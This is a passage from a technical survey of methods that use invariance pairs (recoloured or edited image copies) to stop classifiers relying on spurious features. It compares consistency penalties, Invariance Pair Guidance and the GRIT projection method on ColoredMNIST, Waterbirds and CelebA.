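| Copies added without pairing | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| Matching probabilities (KL) | 34.8 | 40.3 |
| Matching probabilities (JS) | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Matching all logits | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| Matching all features | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| Matching the labelled class's logit | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Logit Attribution Matching | 36.4 | 41.2 |

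With targeted copies, Logit Attribution Matching gains 11.0 points in total, with 6.3 coming from the extra images and 4.7 from the pairing. With generic copies, it gains 6.2 points, 3.6 from the images and 2.6 from the pairing. Pairing contributes about two-fifths of the gain in both cases.

Matching the wrong quantity can cancel this benefit. Matching all logits or all features did worse than adding the copies without pairing. The focus on one class, to which Gao and colleagues attribute their method's advantage, can't fully explain it, because matching all probabilities by KL divergence scored 40.3 with targeted copies, better than matching the labelled class's logit alone. The focus on one class mattered more in their variant with a second animal in every picture, where all the methods that match every class did worse than unpaired copies.

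The toy model shows why penalising disagreement within pairs can help more than adding the recoloured copies as extra training data. If we recolour 5% of the images and add the copies with their labels, least squares gives shape a weight of 0.33 and colour 0.53, so test accuracy stays at 10%. Shape gets the larger weight only once the copies cover more than a sixth of the images. Until then, there are too few copies to offset the correlation in the other images, whereas the penalty acts directly on the colour weight. If we recolour every image, colour no longer predicts the label, and ordinary training removes the colour weight without the penalty.

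Experiments show a similar pattern. On ImageNet-9, Gao and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy by pairing only 5% of the training images with black-background copies. Adding such copies of all the training images without pairing gave slightly lower accuracy, 87.8%.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give a more extreme example from their experiment with compressed photographs. Adding 5,000 recompressed copies to the training set left an ordinary network's error rate at about 65% when the association between compression and glasses reversed. The copies were as heavily compressed as the other photographs with glasses, so they left the association intact. When the penalty used the same copies as pairs, the error rate was 13%.

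Yang and colleagues explain the difference for linear regression. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and $N$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the pairs vary in $d_{\text{aug}}$ directions that don't affect the answer. The expected excess error is then

$$\text{with equality on pairs: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{with added copies: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

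where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$, depending on the copies. Equality removes $d_{\text{aug}}$ directions from the problem, so the same data has fewer weights to determine. With 30 inputs, 50 examples, noise of variance 1 and pairs that vary in 25 directions, the error is 0.1 with equality and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 with added copies.

They also compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using 10,000 labelled images and seven distorted copies of each. Adding the labelled copies to the training set gave 69.4% accuracy. Penalising differences in the predictions, with labels only for the originals, gave 70.6% at $\lambda = 5$ but about 68.6% at both $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 20$. The penalty's advantage was larger with one copy of each image (70.1% against 67.9%). It disappeared when they applied ten distortions in a row to each copy, probably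 because some copies no longer showed the labelled object. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so these results show how efficiently the methods use data, not how robust they are to a distribution shift.

Stronger pretrained networks leave less room for improvement on iWildCam. Using a large version of CLIP, Gao and colleagues scored 46.0 with a standard fine-tuning method, 47.1 with targeted copies, and 48.7 with both targeted copies and Logit Attribution Matching.

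### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use a consistency penalty as a baseline. Bai and colleagues added a penalty on logit differences to eight training methods, using fixed features from a CLIP network and about 250 pairs per dataset. The penalty raised average accuracy for all eight methods on both ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. For ordinary training, test accuracy on ColoredMNIST rose from 17.0% to 57.2%, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 52.7% to 66.8%. The smallest gain was 0.05 points, for a method that already used differences between training environments and scored 65.3%.

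The 57.2% is well below the 75% achievable from shape. Their own method, which removes certain directions from the features before training, did better than the penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons. When the pairs are noisy, a squared penalty also suppresses useful features.

Their results on UrbanCars show how much the choice of pairs matters. With 256 pairs that varied only the background, the penalty raised accuracy on cars with a mismatched background from 45.4% to 85.7%. But accuracy on cars with a mismatched object fell from 76.0% to 65.1%, which suggests that the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. Splitting the same number of pairs equally between the two attributes gave 76.0% accuracy with a mismatched background and 84.4% with a mismatched object. Worst-group accuracy was 68.3% with the mixture and 52.9% with background pairs alone.

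Ibrahim and colleagues use a consistency penalty to train the causal model behind their generated X-rays, and extend the penalty to edits that should change the prediction. Suppose age affects the risk of a disease. An edit that adds signs of the disease shouldn't change the patient's predicted age, so the penalty compares the age predictions before and after the edit. An edit that changes the age may change the disease, so the penalty compares the new disease prediction with the value the causal model implies. If the original X-ray has no label for one of these variables, the model fills it in with its own prediction. The penalty's reliability depends on whether the assumed direction of cause and effect is correct.

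Other researchers add edited images to the training set without any pairing penalty. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) adapts a 2023 procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator edits a training image to push the classifier towards a different class. A teacher (a person or an automatic method) then judges whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the answer. If the edit left that feature unchanged, the procedure adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. Otherwise it discards the image. This avoids choosing $\lambda$ and targets the classifier's weaknesses, but it depends on the teacher's judgement.

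An older form of regularisation can still match newer methods on simple attributes if it has enough augmented copies. Surner and colleagues list a test accuracy of 73.1% on ColoredMNIST for DAIR, which needs augmented copies of the whole training set. Their own method scored 72.8% with far fewer pairs. It corrects the model on the pairs in a separate step before each ordinary update, which avoids a fixed weighted sum of losses.

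## Correcting the model before each ordinary training step

A consistency penalty is added to the task loss in a weighted sum, so training can settle on a compromise between them. In the toy ColoredMNIST with $\lambda = 0.1$, the resulting model still follows colour for every digit. *Invariance Pair-Guided Learning* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) proposed separating the two, so that each training iteration first corrects the model on a batch of pairs, then takes an ordinary step whose length depends on the correction. Surner and colleagues revised the method for a 2026 journal article and renamed it Invariance Pair Guidance.

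### Two steps instead of one sum

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. If we add two losses, their gradients also add, and the gradients can cancel at parameter values that still violate a constraint.

Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with a single parameter that must lie between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. With the constraint added to the loss as a penalty, training can end at about 2.27, outside both ranges. Their own method keeps the loss unchanged and, while the parameter violates the constraint, adds a push towards the permitted values that is 1.5 times as long as the task gradient. The parameter therefore moves towards the permitted values even if the task gradient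 points the opposite way, and training can end at 2.

They also trained small networks to predict household spending under constraints, such as that spending must not exceed the household's income. Over four runs, these networks satisfied 99.9% of the constraints on average, compared with 95.9% for networks trained with a penalty. Surner and colleagues adopted the idea of a dominant correction, but they adjust the length of the task gradient to suit the correction instead of adjusting the correction to suit the task gradient.

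### What the correction compares

The correction works on the contributions that each internal feature makes to each class's logit. With the notation of the previous section, these form a matrix with one row per feature and one column per class:

$$R_{uk}(x) = \phi_u(x)\,w_{uk}.$$

Adding up column $k$ gives the logit for class $k$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced this matrix in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* and called it the rationale. They prefer it to features, which leave out the classifier's weights, and to logits, which only give the sum of the contributions.

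Chen and colleagues pulled the rationale of every training image towards a running average for its class, without using pairs. They assumed that a good model recognises all images of a class by the same evidence. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this worked better than matching features or logits. Invariance pairs require a weaker assumption, because the model can use different evidence to recognise a gull and a duck as waterbirds, as long as it uses the same evidence for the same gull over water and over land.

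Logit Attribution Matching, from the previous section, compares only the column for the labelled class. The full rationale covers every class, so it suits pairs that share the evidence for all classes. This difference matters little in Surner and colleagues' experiments, which all have two classes, but it could cause problems with photographs that show both a giraffe and a zebra.

**The alignment loss.** The 2025 version sorts each pair so that all the first members share one value of the nuisance attribute and all the second members share the other, for example red digits first and green digits second. It then averages the rationales of each side over the batch and measures the distance between the averages:

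$$\mathcal{L}_A = \lVert \bar R_1 - \bar R_2 \rVert.$$

The norm is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the matrix, which measures the strongest single pattern in the difference. Averaging tends to cancel accidental differences within pairs, such as a slightly different pen stroke, but it can also cancel real reliance on the nuisance attribute. If turning a digit green raises a feature's contribution for half the digits and lowers it equally for the other half, the two averages are the same and the loss is zero. The method could therefore fail to correct the exclusive-or classifier described earlier.

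**The margin loss.** A network can also lower the alignment loss by shrinking every contribution towards zero. The 2026 version adds a margin loss to prevent this. A margin loss is generally zero when some quantity $q$ is at least a chosen margin $m$ and positive otherwise, as in $\max(0, m - q)$. Surner and colleagues set $m$ to 0.08 on ColoredMNIST, 0.1 on Waterbirds-100 and 1.5 on CelebA. The alignment and margin losses together form the corrective loss $\mathcal{L}_C$, whose gradient is $g_C$.

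### One iteration

The length of the ordinary step depends on $\delta$, the disagreement rate among the pairs in the current batch. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$ for this rate and a fraction $\alpha$ below 1. If $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the task loss, the ordinary step uses

$$g_T = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\lVert g_C\rVert\,\dfrac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert} & \text{if } \delta \ge \tau,\\[2ex] \nabla L \cdot \min\left\{1,\; \dfrac{2\max(\lVert g_C\rVert, \varepsilon)}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}\right\} & \text{if } \delta < \tau. \end{cases}$$

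On Waterbirds-100, each iteration draws 128 training images and 128 pairs. The network processes the pairs, and the first update moves its parameters against the corrective gradient $g_C$. The algorithm then counts the pairs that received two different predictions and computes the task gradient on the labelled images. If too many pairs disagree, it sets the task gradient's length to $\alpha$ times that of the corrective gradient. Otherwise, it caps the task gradient's length at twice that of the corrective gradient. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps ordinary learning going when the corrective gradient is close to zero. The second update moves the parameters against the resulting task gradient $g_T$.

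The toy ColoredMNIST shows how this differs from a weighted sum. A digit and its recoloured copy differ only in colour's contribution, so we can leave out the margin and use $4w_c^2$ as the corrective loss, which has gradient $8w_c$. The weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.1$ settles at $w_c = 0.41$, where the corrective gradient is 3.29. Multiplying by $\lambda$ reduces that to 0.33, which cancels the task gradient of −0.33. With the new rule and $\alpha = 0.5$, the task gradient at the same point has length 1.64. It still pushes the colour weight up, but the correction pushes it down twice as hard, so the weight keeps falling.

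### The descent theorem

Surner and colleagues prove that the corrective loss falls at every step for which $\delta \ge \tau$, provided that the learning rate is small enough. The proof requires the corrective loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance the parameters move. A step along $g_C + g_T$ then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\theta_{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_C(\theta_k) - \eta\left[(1-\alpha) - \frac{M\eta}{2}(1+\alpha)^2\right]\lVert g_C\rVert^2.$$

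The term $1-\alpha$ covers the worst case, in which the task gradient directly opposes the correction and undoes a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The second term allows for curvature. The bracket is positive if

$$\eta < \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{M(1+\alpha)^2},$$

which is $1.49/M$ for $\alpha = 0.1$, $0.44/M$ for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $0.06/M$ for $\alpha = 0.9$. A larger $\alpha$ lets the model learn the task faster but leaves much less room for error in the learning rate.

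A corollary is that, under two more assumptions, the disagreement rate falls below any positive threshold in a finite number of steps, and reaches exactly zero when $\tau = 0$. The first assumption, feasibility, is that some parameter setting brings the alignment error to zero. The second, convexity, is that the loss at a point between two settings is never above the straight line joining their losses. Without convexity, the loss could keep falling but level off at a local minimum where many pairs disagree.

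Neural networks aren't convex in this sense. Suppose one feature changes by $d$ within a pair and has weight $w$, so that it contributes $(wd)^2$ to the squared disagreement. The network can remove this disagreement by making the feature stable ($w=1$, $d=0$) or by ignoring it ($w=0$, $d=1$). Halfway between these solutions, at $w = d = \tfrac12$, the squared disagreement is $1/16$, which is higher than at either end. Smoothness also holds only locally, because no single $M$ bounds the curvature for all weights. The assumptions may hold in a small region around a good solution, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach it from a random start.

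The theorem also describes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. The ratio between the lengths of two gradients therefore doesn't directly give the ratio between the lengths of the resulting steps. Each step also uses a different random batch of pairs.

Surner and colleagues recorded a simpler training run, repeated ten times, that used all the ColoredMNIST data at every step for 1,500 passes. The corrective loss and the disagreement rate rose during the first 100 passes, then fell to zero. If the correction was active from the start, the early rise means that the conditions for steady descent did not hold at that stage. The later part of the run fits the intended behaviour well. The task loss never went below about 0.6, and in the toy version the lowest loss achievable is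 0.56 from shape alone and 0.35 from shape and colour together. The correction evidently kept the network from using colour to reduce the loss further.

### Results on the three datasets

The 2026 results are averages over ten trials with different random seeds, and the ± figures are standard deviations across trials. Results are test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets. The figures for ordinary training come from the 2025 version.

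| Dataset | Pairs | Invariance Pair Guidance | Ordinary training | Other results for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 1,208 | 72.8% ± 0.5 | about 16% | 73.1%, network trained on greyscale digits |
| Waterbirds-100 | 124 | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 37.2% | 56.7%, best alternative listed |
| CelebA | 1,208 | 74.7% ± 8.8 | 47.8% | 81.1%, Just Train Twice; 88.9%, group DRO |

On ColoredMNIST, the network does almost as well as one given no colour information. The random label flips that Arjovsky and colleagues built into the dataset cap the score at 75%. A model that classifies the shape correctly with probability $a$ scores $0.25 + 0.5a$ against the flipped labels, so 72.8% corresponds to about 96% on the true labels.

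The Waterbirds-100 result is the strongest, because no training image shows a bird on the wrong background, so reweighting the examples can't help. The 56.7% comes from Petryk and colleagues' method, which uses text to direct a network's attention and has no access to pairs. The gap of almost 30 points therefore reflects both the extra information in the pairs and the way of training on them.

CelebA is the only one of the three datasets whose correlation comes from real photographs. On CelebA, the method does worse than Just Train Twice, which needs neither pairs nor group annotations for its training images. An image editor made the CelebA pairs, and they are imperfect. In the 2025 version, combining the method with group DRO gave 89.6% ± 1.3, compared with 88.9% ± 2.3 for group DRO alone, which is too small a difference to establish a gain. Used alone, the 2025 version lowered overall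 accuracy from 94.9% to 89.9%.

### How many pairs, and at what cost

Surner and colleagues used between 40 and 1,208 pairs and found that results varied less between trials as the number of pairs grew. The two versions of the method can also be compared, although they differ in their losses and training settings as well.

| Dataset | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 72.7% with 300 pairs | 72.8% with 1,208 pairs |
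| Waterbirds-100 | 68.6% with 300 pairs | 86.3% with 124 pairs |
| Waterbirds-100-reverse | 84.5% with 300 pairs | 86.7% with 124 pairs |
| CelebA | 73.2% with 271 pairs | 74.7% with 1,208 pairs |

On Waterbirds-100, accuracy rose by almost 18 points with fewer than half as many pairs, so the changes to the method or its settings mattered far more than the number of pairs. On CelebA, using more than four times as many pairs, from a newer image editor, made no clear difference. The number of pairs probably did not limit the result in either case.

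Most of the added computation comes from processing the pairs. With 128 training images and 128 pairs per iteration, the network processes 384 images instead of 128, so each iteration takes roughly three times as much computation as in ordinary training. With 32 pairs, it takes roughly one and a half times as much. Surner and colleagues found that this smaller batch changed accuracy by less than a point on all three datasets, so a developer could start with 32 pairs.

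### Tuning with knowledge of the shift

Surner and colleagues quote most of the competing results from other papers, where the models were tuned and trained differently. For ColoredMNIST, they also used part of the test environment, where the colours are reversed, to choose their settings in 100 automated trials. The final test images were separate, so the model was not trained on them or tuned to them directly. But a developer preparing for an unknown shift would have no sample of it to use for tuning.

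This matters because the settings strongly affect accuracy on ColoredMNIST. With $\tau = 0.1$, accuracy was 68.9% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 48.7% for $\alpha = 0.9$. A developer who tuned on data with the training colours would see accuracy rise as the correction weakened, as with the penalty weight $\lambda$ in the toy model. On Waterbirds-100 and CelebA, tuning used worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group annotations for those images.

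For new datasets, Surner and colleagues suggest starting with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0$. These defaults would make the method less dependent on tuning data, though the main results on ColoredMNIST and CelebA use $\alpha = 0.5$.

They also tested the effect of label noise on two easier versions of ColoredMNIST, with clean labels in the test set. Accuracy was 97.5% with clean training labels and 94.6% when they flipped a quarter of the training labels after choosing the colours. These versions are easier than the original because the colours follow the labels from before any flips, so colour adds nothing to what shape already reveals. In the toy model, least squares would give colour zero weight even without pairs. The experiment therefore shows that noisy labels lowered accuracy by about three points, but not whether the method works when colour predicts the label better than shape does.

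### Whether the adaptive switch matters

The threshold $\tau$ is meant to relax the correction once the model agrees on enough pairs. The reported settings for ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100 use $\tau = 0$. The disagreement rate $\delta$ is never negative, so the condition $\delta \ge \tau$ always holds and the correction is never relaxed. Surner and colleagues' ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, compares the full method with continuous correction, a variant that also sets $\tau = 0$. The two are therefore the same procedure on these datasets, and the variant's scores of 72.8% and 86.1% only repeat the main result.

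On CelebA, $\tau$ is 0.001. A single disagreement in a batch of 128 pairs gives a rate of 0.008, so the switch releases only when every pair agrees. Surner and colleagues attribute the method's advantage on CelebA to tolerating some mismatches, but this threshold allows none within a batch. The full method scored 74.7% and continuous correction 70.9%, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 9.0 over ten trials each. The 3.8-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 4 and could easily be due to chance.

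Looser thresholds show what happens when the switch does release. These are the results with $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Threshold | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.9% | 81.0% | 68.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.2% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 15.3% | 78.4% | 71.7% |

With a threshold of 0.9, the strict rule applies only while at least nine pairs in ten disagree. On ColoredMNIST, the model then does no better than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds-100, it keeps most of its gain, which suggests that much of the gain there comes from the corrective step and the cap on the task gradient. The results probably differ because the bird predicts the label perfectly in Waterbirds-100, so the two updates seldom conflict, whereas in ColoredMNIST any reduction in the model's reliance on colour raises its training loss. On CelebA, the differences are again within the spread of the trials.

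### What the failure of a plain sum shows

Another ablation tests the main claim, that scaling the gradients works better than adding losses. Surner and colleagues applied the task loss and the alignment loss without scaling. This scored 10.2% on ColoredMNIST, 33.1% on Waterbirds-100 and 72.2% on CelebA. They conclude that simply adding the losses can't control the spurious correlation.

The 10% on ColoredMNIST is what a model that always follows colour would score. The toy model also gives 10% for a weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.1$, but 75% with $\lambda = 0.25$. A weighted sum can therefore fail completely at one weight and succeed at a slightly larger one, and Surner and colleagues report no search for a good weight. The ablation also drops the margin loss, so it changes two things at once.

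Other work shows that a fixed weighted sum can succeed on this dataset. DAIR, which Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, proposed, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\sqrt{\ell(x,y)} - \sqrt{\ell(x',y')}\right)^2$$

to the average loss on an input and its altered copy. It compares how well the model does on the two inputs, not what it outputs, so it also works when the alteration changes the right answer. With two classes and the same label for both members, equal losses imply equal outputs. Huang and colleagues tune $\lambda$ for each task and found that the best values ranged from 0.2 to 100. Surner and colleagues list DAIR's accuracy on ColoredMNIST as 72.6% or 73.1%, depending on how it chooses the copies, which matches their own method.

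This is an imperfect counterexample because DAIR recolours the whole training set, which can remove the correlation even without a penalty. When Surner and colleagues gave their own method new pairs for every training batch, it scored 73.3%. But Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's penalty and Bai and colleagues' penalty on frozen features both helped while using at most a few hundred pairs.

The ablation therefore shows that one unscaled sum of the losses fails on the two artificial datasets. It does not show whether gradient scaling does better than a well-tuned penalty on the same pairs. On CelebA, the unscaled sum came within 2.5 points of the full method, well inside the spread of the trials, so most of the gain over ordinary training there seems to come from the pairs. A fair test would give gradient scaling and the penalty the same pairs, margin loss and 100 tuning trials.

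## Removing the directions in which pairs differ

The consistency penalty and the corrective gradient both act while the model learns the task, so their effect depends on their strength relative to the task loss. A developer can also use the pairs before that training starts, by finding which parts of a network's internal representation change within pairs, deleting them, and then training as usual on the rest. Bai and colleagues do this in GRIT (Geometric Robustness Invariant Training), which they first posted in 2025 as Noisy Counterfactual Matching.

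### From differences to a projection

GRIT starts from a pretrained network whose parameters stay fixed. The network turns each input $x$ into a list of $d$ numbers, its features $z = \phi(x)$. Bai and colleagues mostly use a version of CLIP with 512 features. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each of the $N$ pairs, subtract one member's features from the other's: $\delta_j = \phi(x_j) - \phi(x'_j)$.
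2. Combine the differences into a covariance matrix, $\tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \delta_j\delta_j^\top$.
3. Compute the eigenvectors $\hat u_1, \hat u_2, \dots$ of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the pairs differ along each.
4. Delete the first $r$ of these directions from the features of every input: $z_{\text{new}} = z - \sum_{a=1}^{r} (\hat u_a^\top z)\,\hat u_a$.
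5. Fit a classifier on the new features, and apply the same deletion to every input in use.

The eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ of $\hat u_a$ is the average squared difference within pairs along that direction. Because the differences are squared, the order of the members in a pair does not matter.

Any classifier the developer fits in step 5 gives the same output when an input is moved any distance along a deleted direction. GRIT therefore works with any training objective, and a developer with group annotations can delete the directions and then run group DRO.

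A penalty on squared output differences uses the same matrix. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, it equals

$$\lambda\, w^\top \tilde\Sigma\, w = \lambda \sum_{a=1}^{d} \lambda_a\, (\hat u_a^\top w)^2.$$

The penalty discourages weight on every direction in proportion to how much the pairs differ along it, even if the difference is an accident of how someone made the pairs. GRIT allows no weight on $r$ directions and does not penalize weight on the others. Suppose the pairs differ along two features, with average squared differences of 4 and 1. If the 4 rises to 9, the penalty on the first feature more than doubles, but deleting the top direction has the same effect as before.

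### Forerunners in speech and text

Bai and colleagues trace the idea to nuisance attribute projection, which Solomonoff and colleagues used in 2005 to remove the effects of the recording channel when recognising speakers. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) uses the technique in a system for deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, treating the language spoken as the nuisance. For each person recorded in at least two languages, the system averages the voice features in each language and subtracts one average from the other. It then scales the differences to equal length and removes the top 30 of 256 directions. Averaging over several recordings reduces accidental variation, and scaling prevents a few large differences from dominating the covariance.

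In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues applied a similar method to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and computed the principal components of the differences. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because of chance variation in how often words occur in a finite text, so they had reason not to rely on a single pair. They hypothesized that the top component captures gender.

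*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) explains that this method finds the gender direction, then removes it only from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Removing it from "she" would delete part of the word's meaning. GRIT removes its directions from every input, which is appropriate only if the attribute is irrelevant throughout the task.

### The toy model with noisy pairs

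The recoloured pairs in the toy ColoredMNIST differ by exactly $(0, 2)$, but real pairs are less exact. Suppose that each difference also contains random noise with variance 0.25 in each direction. With many pairs, the covariance matrix approaches

$$\tilde\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty now discourages weight on shape as well as on colour, and the equations for the best weights become

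$$(1 + 0.25\lambda)\,w_s + 0.35\,w_c = 0.5, \qquad 0.35\,w_s + (1 + 4.25\lambda)\,w_c = 0.7.$$

GRIT deletes the top direction, which is colour, and fits shape without any penalty.

| Training | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Squared error in training | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
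| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top direction removed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With noisy pairs, a small $\lambda$ leaves some weight on colour, and a large one shrinks the weight on shape. The test error is lowest near $\lambda = 3$, at 0.86. As $\lambda$ grows further, both weights go to zero and the error goes to 1, whereas with clean pairs increasing $\lambda$ brought the model closer to the right answer.

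Accuracy is 75% in every row because shape always has the larger weight and so determines the class. The penalty increases the loss here by pulling the model's outputs too close to zero, but it doesn't change which classes the model picks. This matters if someone uses the outputs as a measure of confidence. With many features, noise in the pairs can also affect accuracy, because the penalty shrinks some useful features more than others.

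The table assumes unlimited pairs. With a finite number, noise tilts the top direction slightly away from colour. To a first approximation, the tilt has a standard deviation of $0.26/\sqrt{N}$ radians, or about 15 degrees for one pair and 1.5 degrees for 100. If the tilt is 0.25 radians, the fitted classifier puts a weight of either −0.09 or 0.14 on colour, depending on which way the direction tilts. Noise therefore harms GRIT too. Adding pairs reduces this harm, but it doesn't stop the penalty from shrinking the weight on shape.

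### What has to stay stable

GRIT can help only if the features contain something that predicts the label in the same way before and after the shift. Bai and colleagues assume that there is a set of directions $\mathcal{S}$, the stable subspace, for which

$$P^{(e)}(y \mid z_{\mathcal{S}}) = P_{\text{inv}}(y \mid z_{\mathcal{S}})$$

in every source or target environment $e$. Here $z_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the part of the features that lies in $\mathcal{S}$. The directions perpendicular to $\mathcal{S}$ form the unstable subspace $\mathcal{U}$, and their relationship to the label may change in any way. In the toy model, $\mathcal{S}$ is the shape axis, because a shape of $+1$ means a 75% chance of the label $+1$ however the digits are coloured.

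This assumption allows ColoredMNIST's flipped labels, which the robustness theorem of Gao and colleagues does not, because colour may carry extra information in training as long as shape keeps its own relationship to the label. In return, Bai and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which compares GRIT only with the best predictor that uses stable features.

The assumption also doesn't guarantee that the stable features are useful. If each label is equally common in every environment, a subspace with no features satisfies the assumption, and the best predictor on that subspace gives every image the same output.

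### A bound on the target loss

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the upper limit on the target loss $R_q$ mentioned earlier is

$$R_q(w) \le R_p(w) + C(w) + \rho\,\lVert w_{\mathcal{U}} \rVert.$$

$R_p$ is the source loss, and $C(w)$ covers changes in the distribution of the stable features. Pairs can help to reduce the last term, where $\rho$ measures how far the unstable features shift and $\lVert w_{\mathcal{U}} \rVert$ is the size of the weights on them.

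The main theorem replaces $\lVert w_{\mathcal{U}} \rVert$ with quantities that describe the pairs. It assumes that each observed difference is a clean difference inside $\mathcal{U}$ plus noise. The noise is independent from pair to pair, averages zero and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The clean differences must span $\mathcal{U}$, which has $r_*$ dimensions. The weakest signal, $g$, is the average squared clean difference along the unstable direction in which the pairs vary least, and $\nu = \sigma^2/g$ is the noise relative to that signal.

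If GRIT removes $r \ge r_*$ directions, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the target loss is at most

$$R^*_{\mathcal{S}} + C(w_r) + L\,\lVert \text{extra part of } w^*_{\mathcal{S}} \rVert + K\left[(\sqrt{\nu} + \nu)\sqrt{\frac{h}{N}} + \nu\,\frac{h}{N}\right], \qquad h = d + \log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

The first term, $R^*_{\mathcal{S}}$, is the lowest source loss that any method using only stable features can have. The best stable predictor, with weights $w^*_{\mathcal{S}}$, has this loss. In the toy model, with squared error instead of the theorem's logistic loss, this term is 0.75.

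The second term covers changes in the stable features, as before.

The third term accounts for the extra loss from removing more than $r_*$ directions. It depends on the product of $L$, a measure of how large the features are, and the amount of the best stable predictor's weight that lies along the extra directions. It is zero if those directions carry no useful information. Removing both directions in the toy model would delete shape as well as colour and raise the squared error from 0.75 to 1. The actual increase in loss is often much smaller than this term. If GRIT has found the unstable directions exactly, a refined version of the bound limits the increase in source loss to an eighth of the term's square, so a term of 0.2 means an increase of at most 0.005.

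The last term covers errors in estimating the unstable directions. The factor $K$ grows with the size of the shift and of the classifier's weights. When $N$ is larger than $h$, the bracket shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Doubling the noise $\nu$ requires about twice as many pairs for the same bound when $\nu$ is small, and about four times as many when $\nu$ is large. Bai and colleagues construct cases in which GRIT's target loss exceeds that of the best stable predictor by an amount of this order with probability at least 1/64, so the dependence on pair count and noise isn't an artefact of the proof.

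The bound shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't give a usable number of pairs. With 512 features, 256 pairs, noise a tenth as large as the weakest signal and $\eta = 0.05$, the bracket comes to 0.79 before we multiply by $K$, which contains a constant of unknown size. For comparison, a classifier that always outputs 50% has a loss of 0.69. The theorem also assumes unlimited labelled data. Bai and colleagues accept that their bounds explain dependencies rather than certify individual results.

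The noise condition fails if an image editor leaves the same traces in every pair. In the earlier calculation for edited portraits, $d$ was the shift due to gender and $s$ the shift due to the editor's traces. With equal numbers of edits in both directions, the covariance is $dd^\top + ss^\top$, so GRIT may delete the traces along with gender. This is harmless if the editor only smooths skin. But if it darkens hair in every portrait, GRIT may delete hair colour, and adding more pairs will only make that deletion more precise.

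### Removing too few directions

When $r < r_*$, which the theorem doesn't cover, at least $r_* - r$ unstable dimensions remain available to the classifier. Bai and colleagues prove that if the classifier puts any weight on them, some shift of the unstable features makes it wrong on almost every input and raises its loss without limit.

A classifier may not use the remaining directions, but in some constructed cases ordinary fitting does use them. In one family of cases, the classifier can be wrong on 1% of the source and 99% of the target, while the best stable predictor is wrong on 25% of both. This can happen even when the pairs are free of noise, however many there are. It happens because GRIT ranks directions by how much the pairs differ along them, not by how well the directions predict the label. A cue that changes only slightly within pairs can rank last and still be the best predictor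 in training.

Removing too many directions does less harm in the worst case than removing too few. If GRIT removes every direction, the classifier gives the same output for every input, which is useless but no worse than guessing. This suggests removing more directions when in doubt. However, as with the penalty weight, tuning on ordinary validation data tends to lead to the opposite choice, removing fewer.

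### Coverage and precision

A good collection of pairs needs both coverage and precision. Coverage is how fully the pairs vary the nuisance attributes that matter at deployment, and precision is how well they keep the content fixed. In GRIT's terms, good coverage means the differences include every relevant unstable direction, and good precision means the method doesn't delete stable directions that predict the label.

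Coverage and precision are properties of the whole collection. A thousand pairs that exchange red and green have no more coverage than one clean pair. An individual pair can contain an accidental change in pen stroke without harming precision, because GRIT uses the total variation over all pairs. Bai and colleagues show that the top $r_*$ directions are exactly the unstable ones if the covariance doesn't mix stable and unstable directions and the pairs vary more along every unstable direction than along any stable one. For a fixed total clean variation, the signal in the weakest unstable direction is largest when the variation is equal in all unstable directions, so balanced collections are best by this measure.

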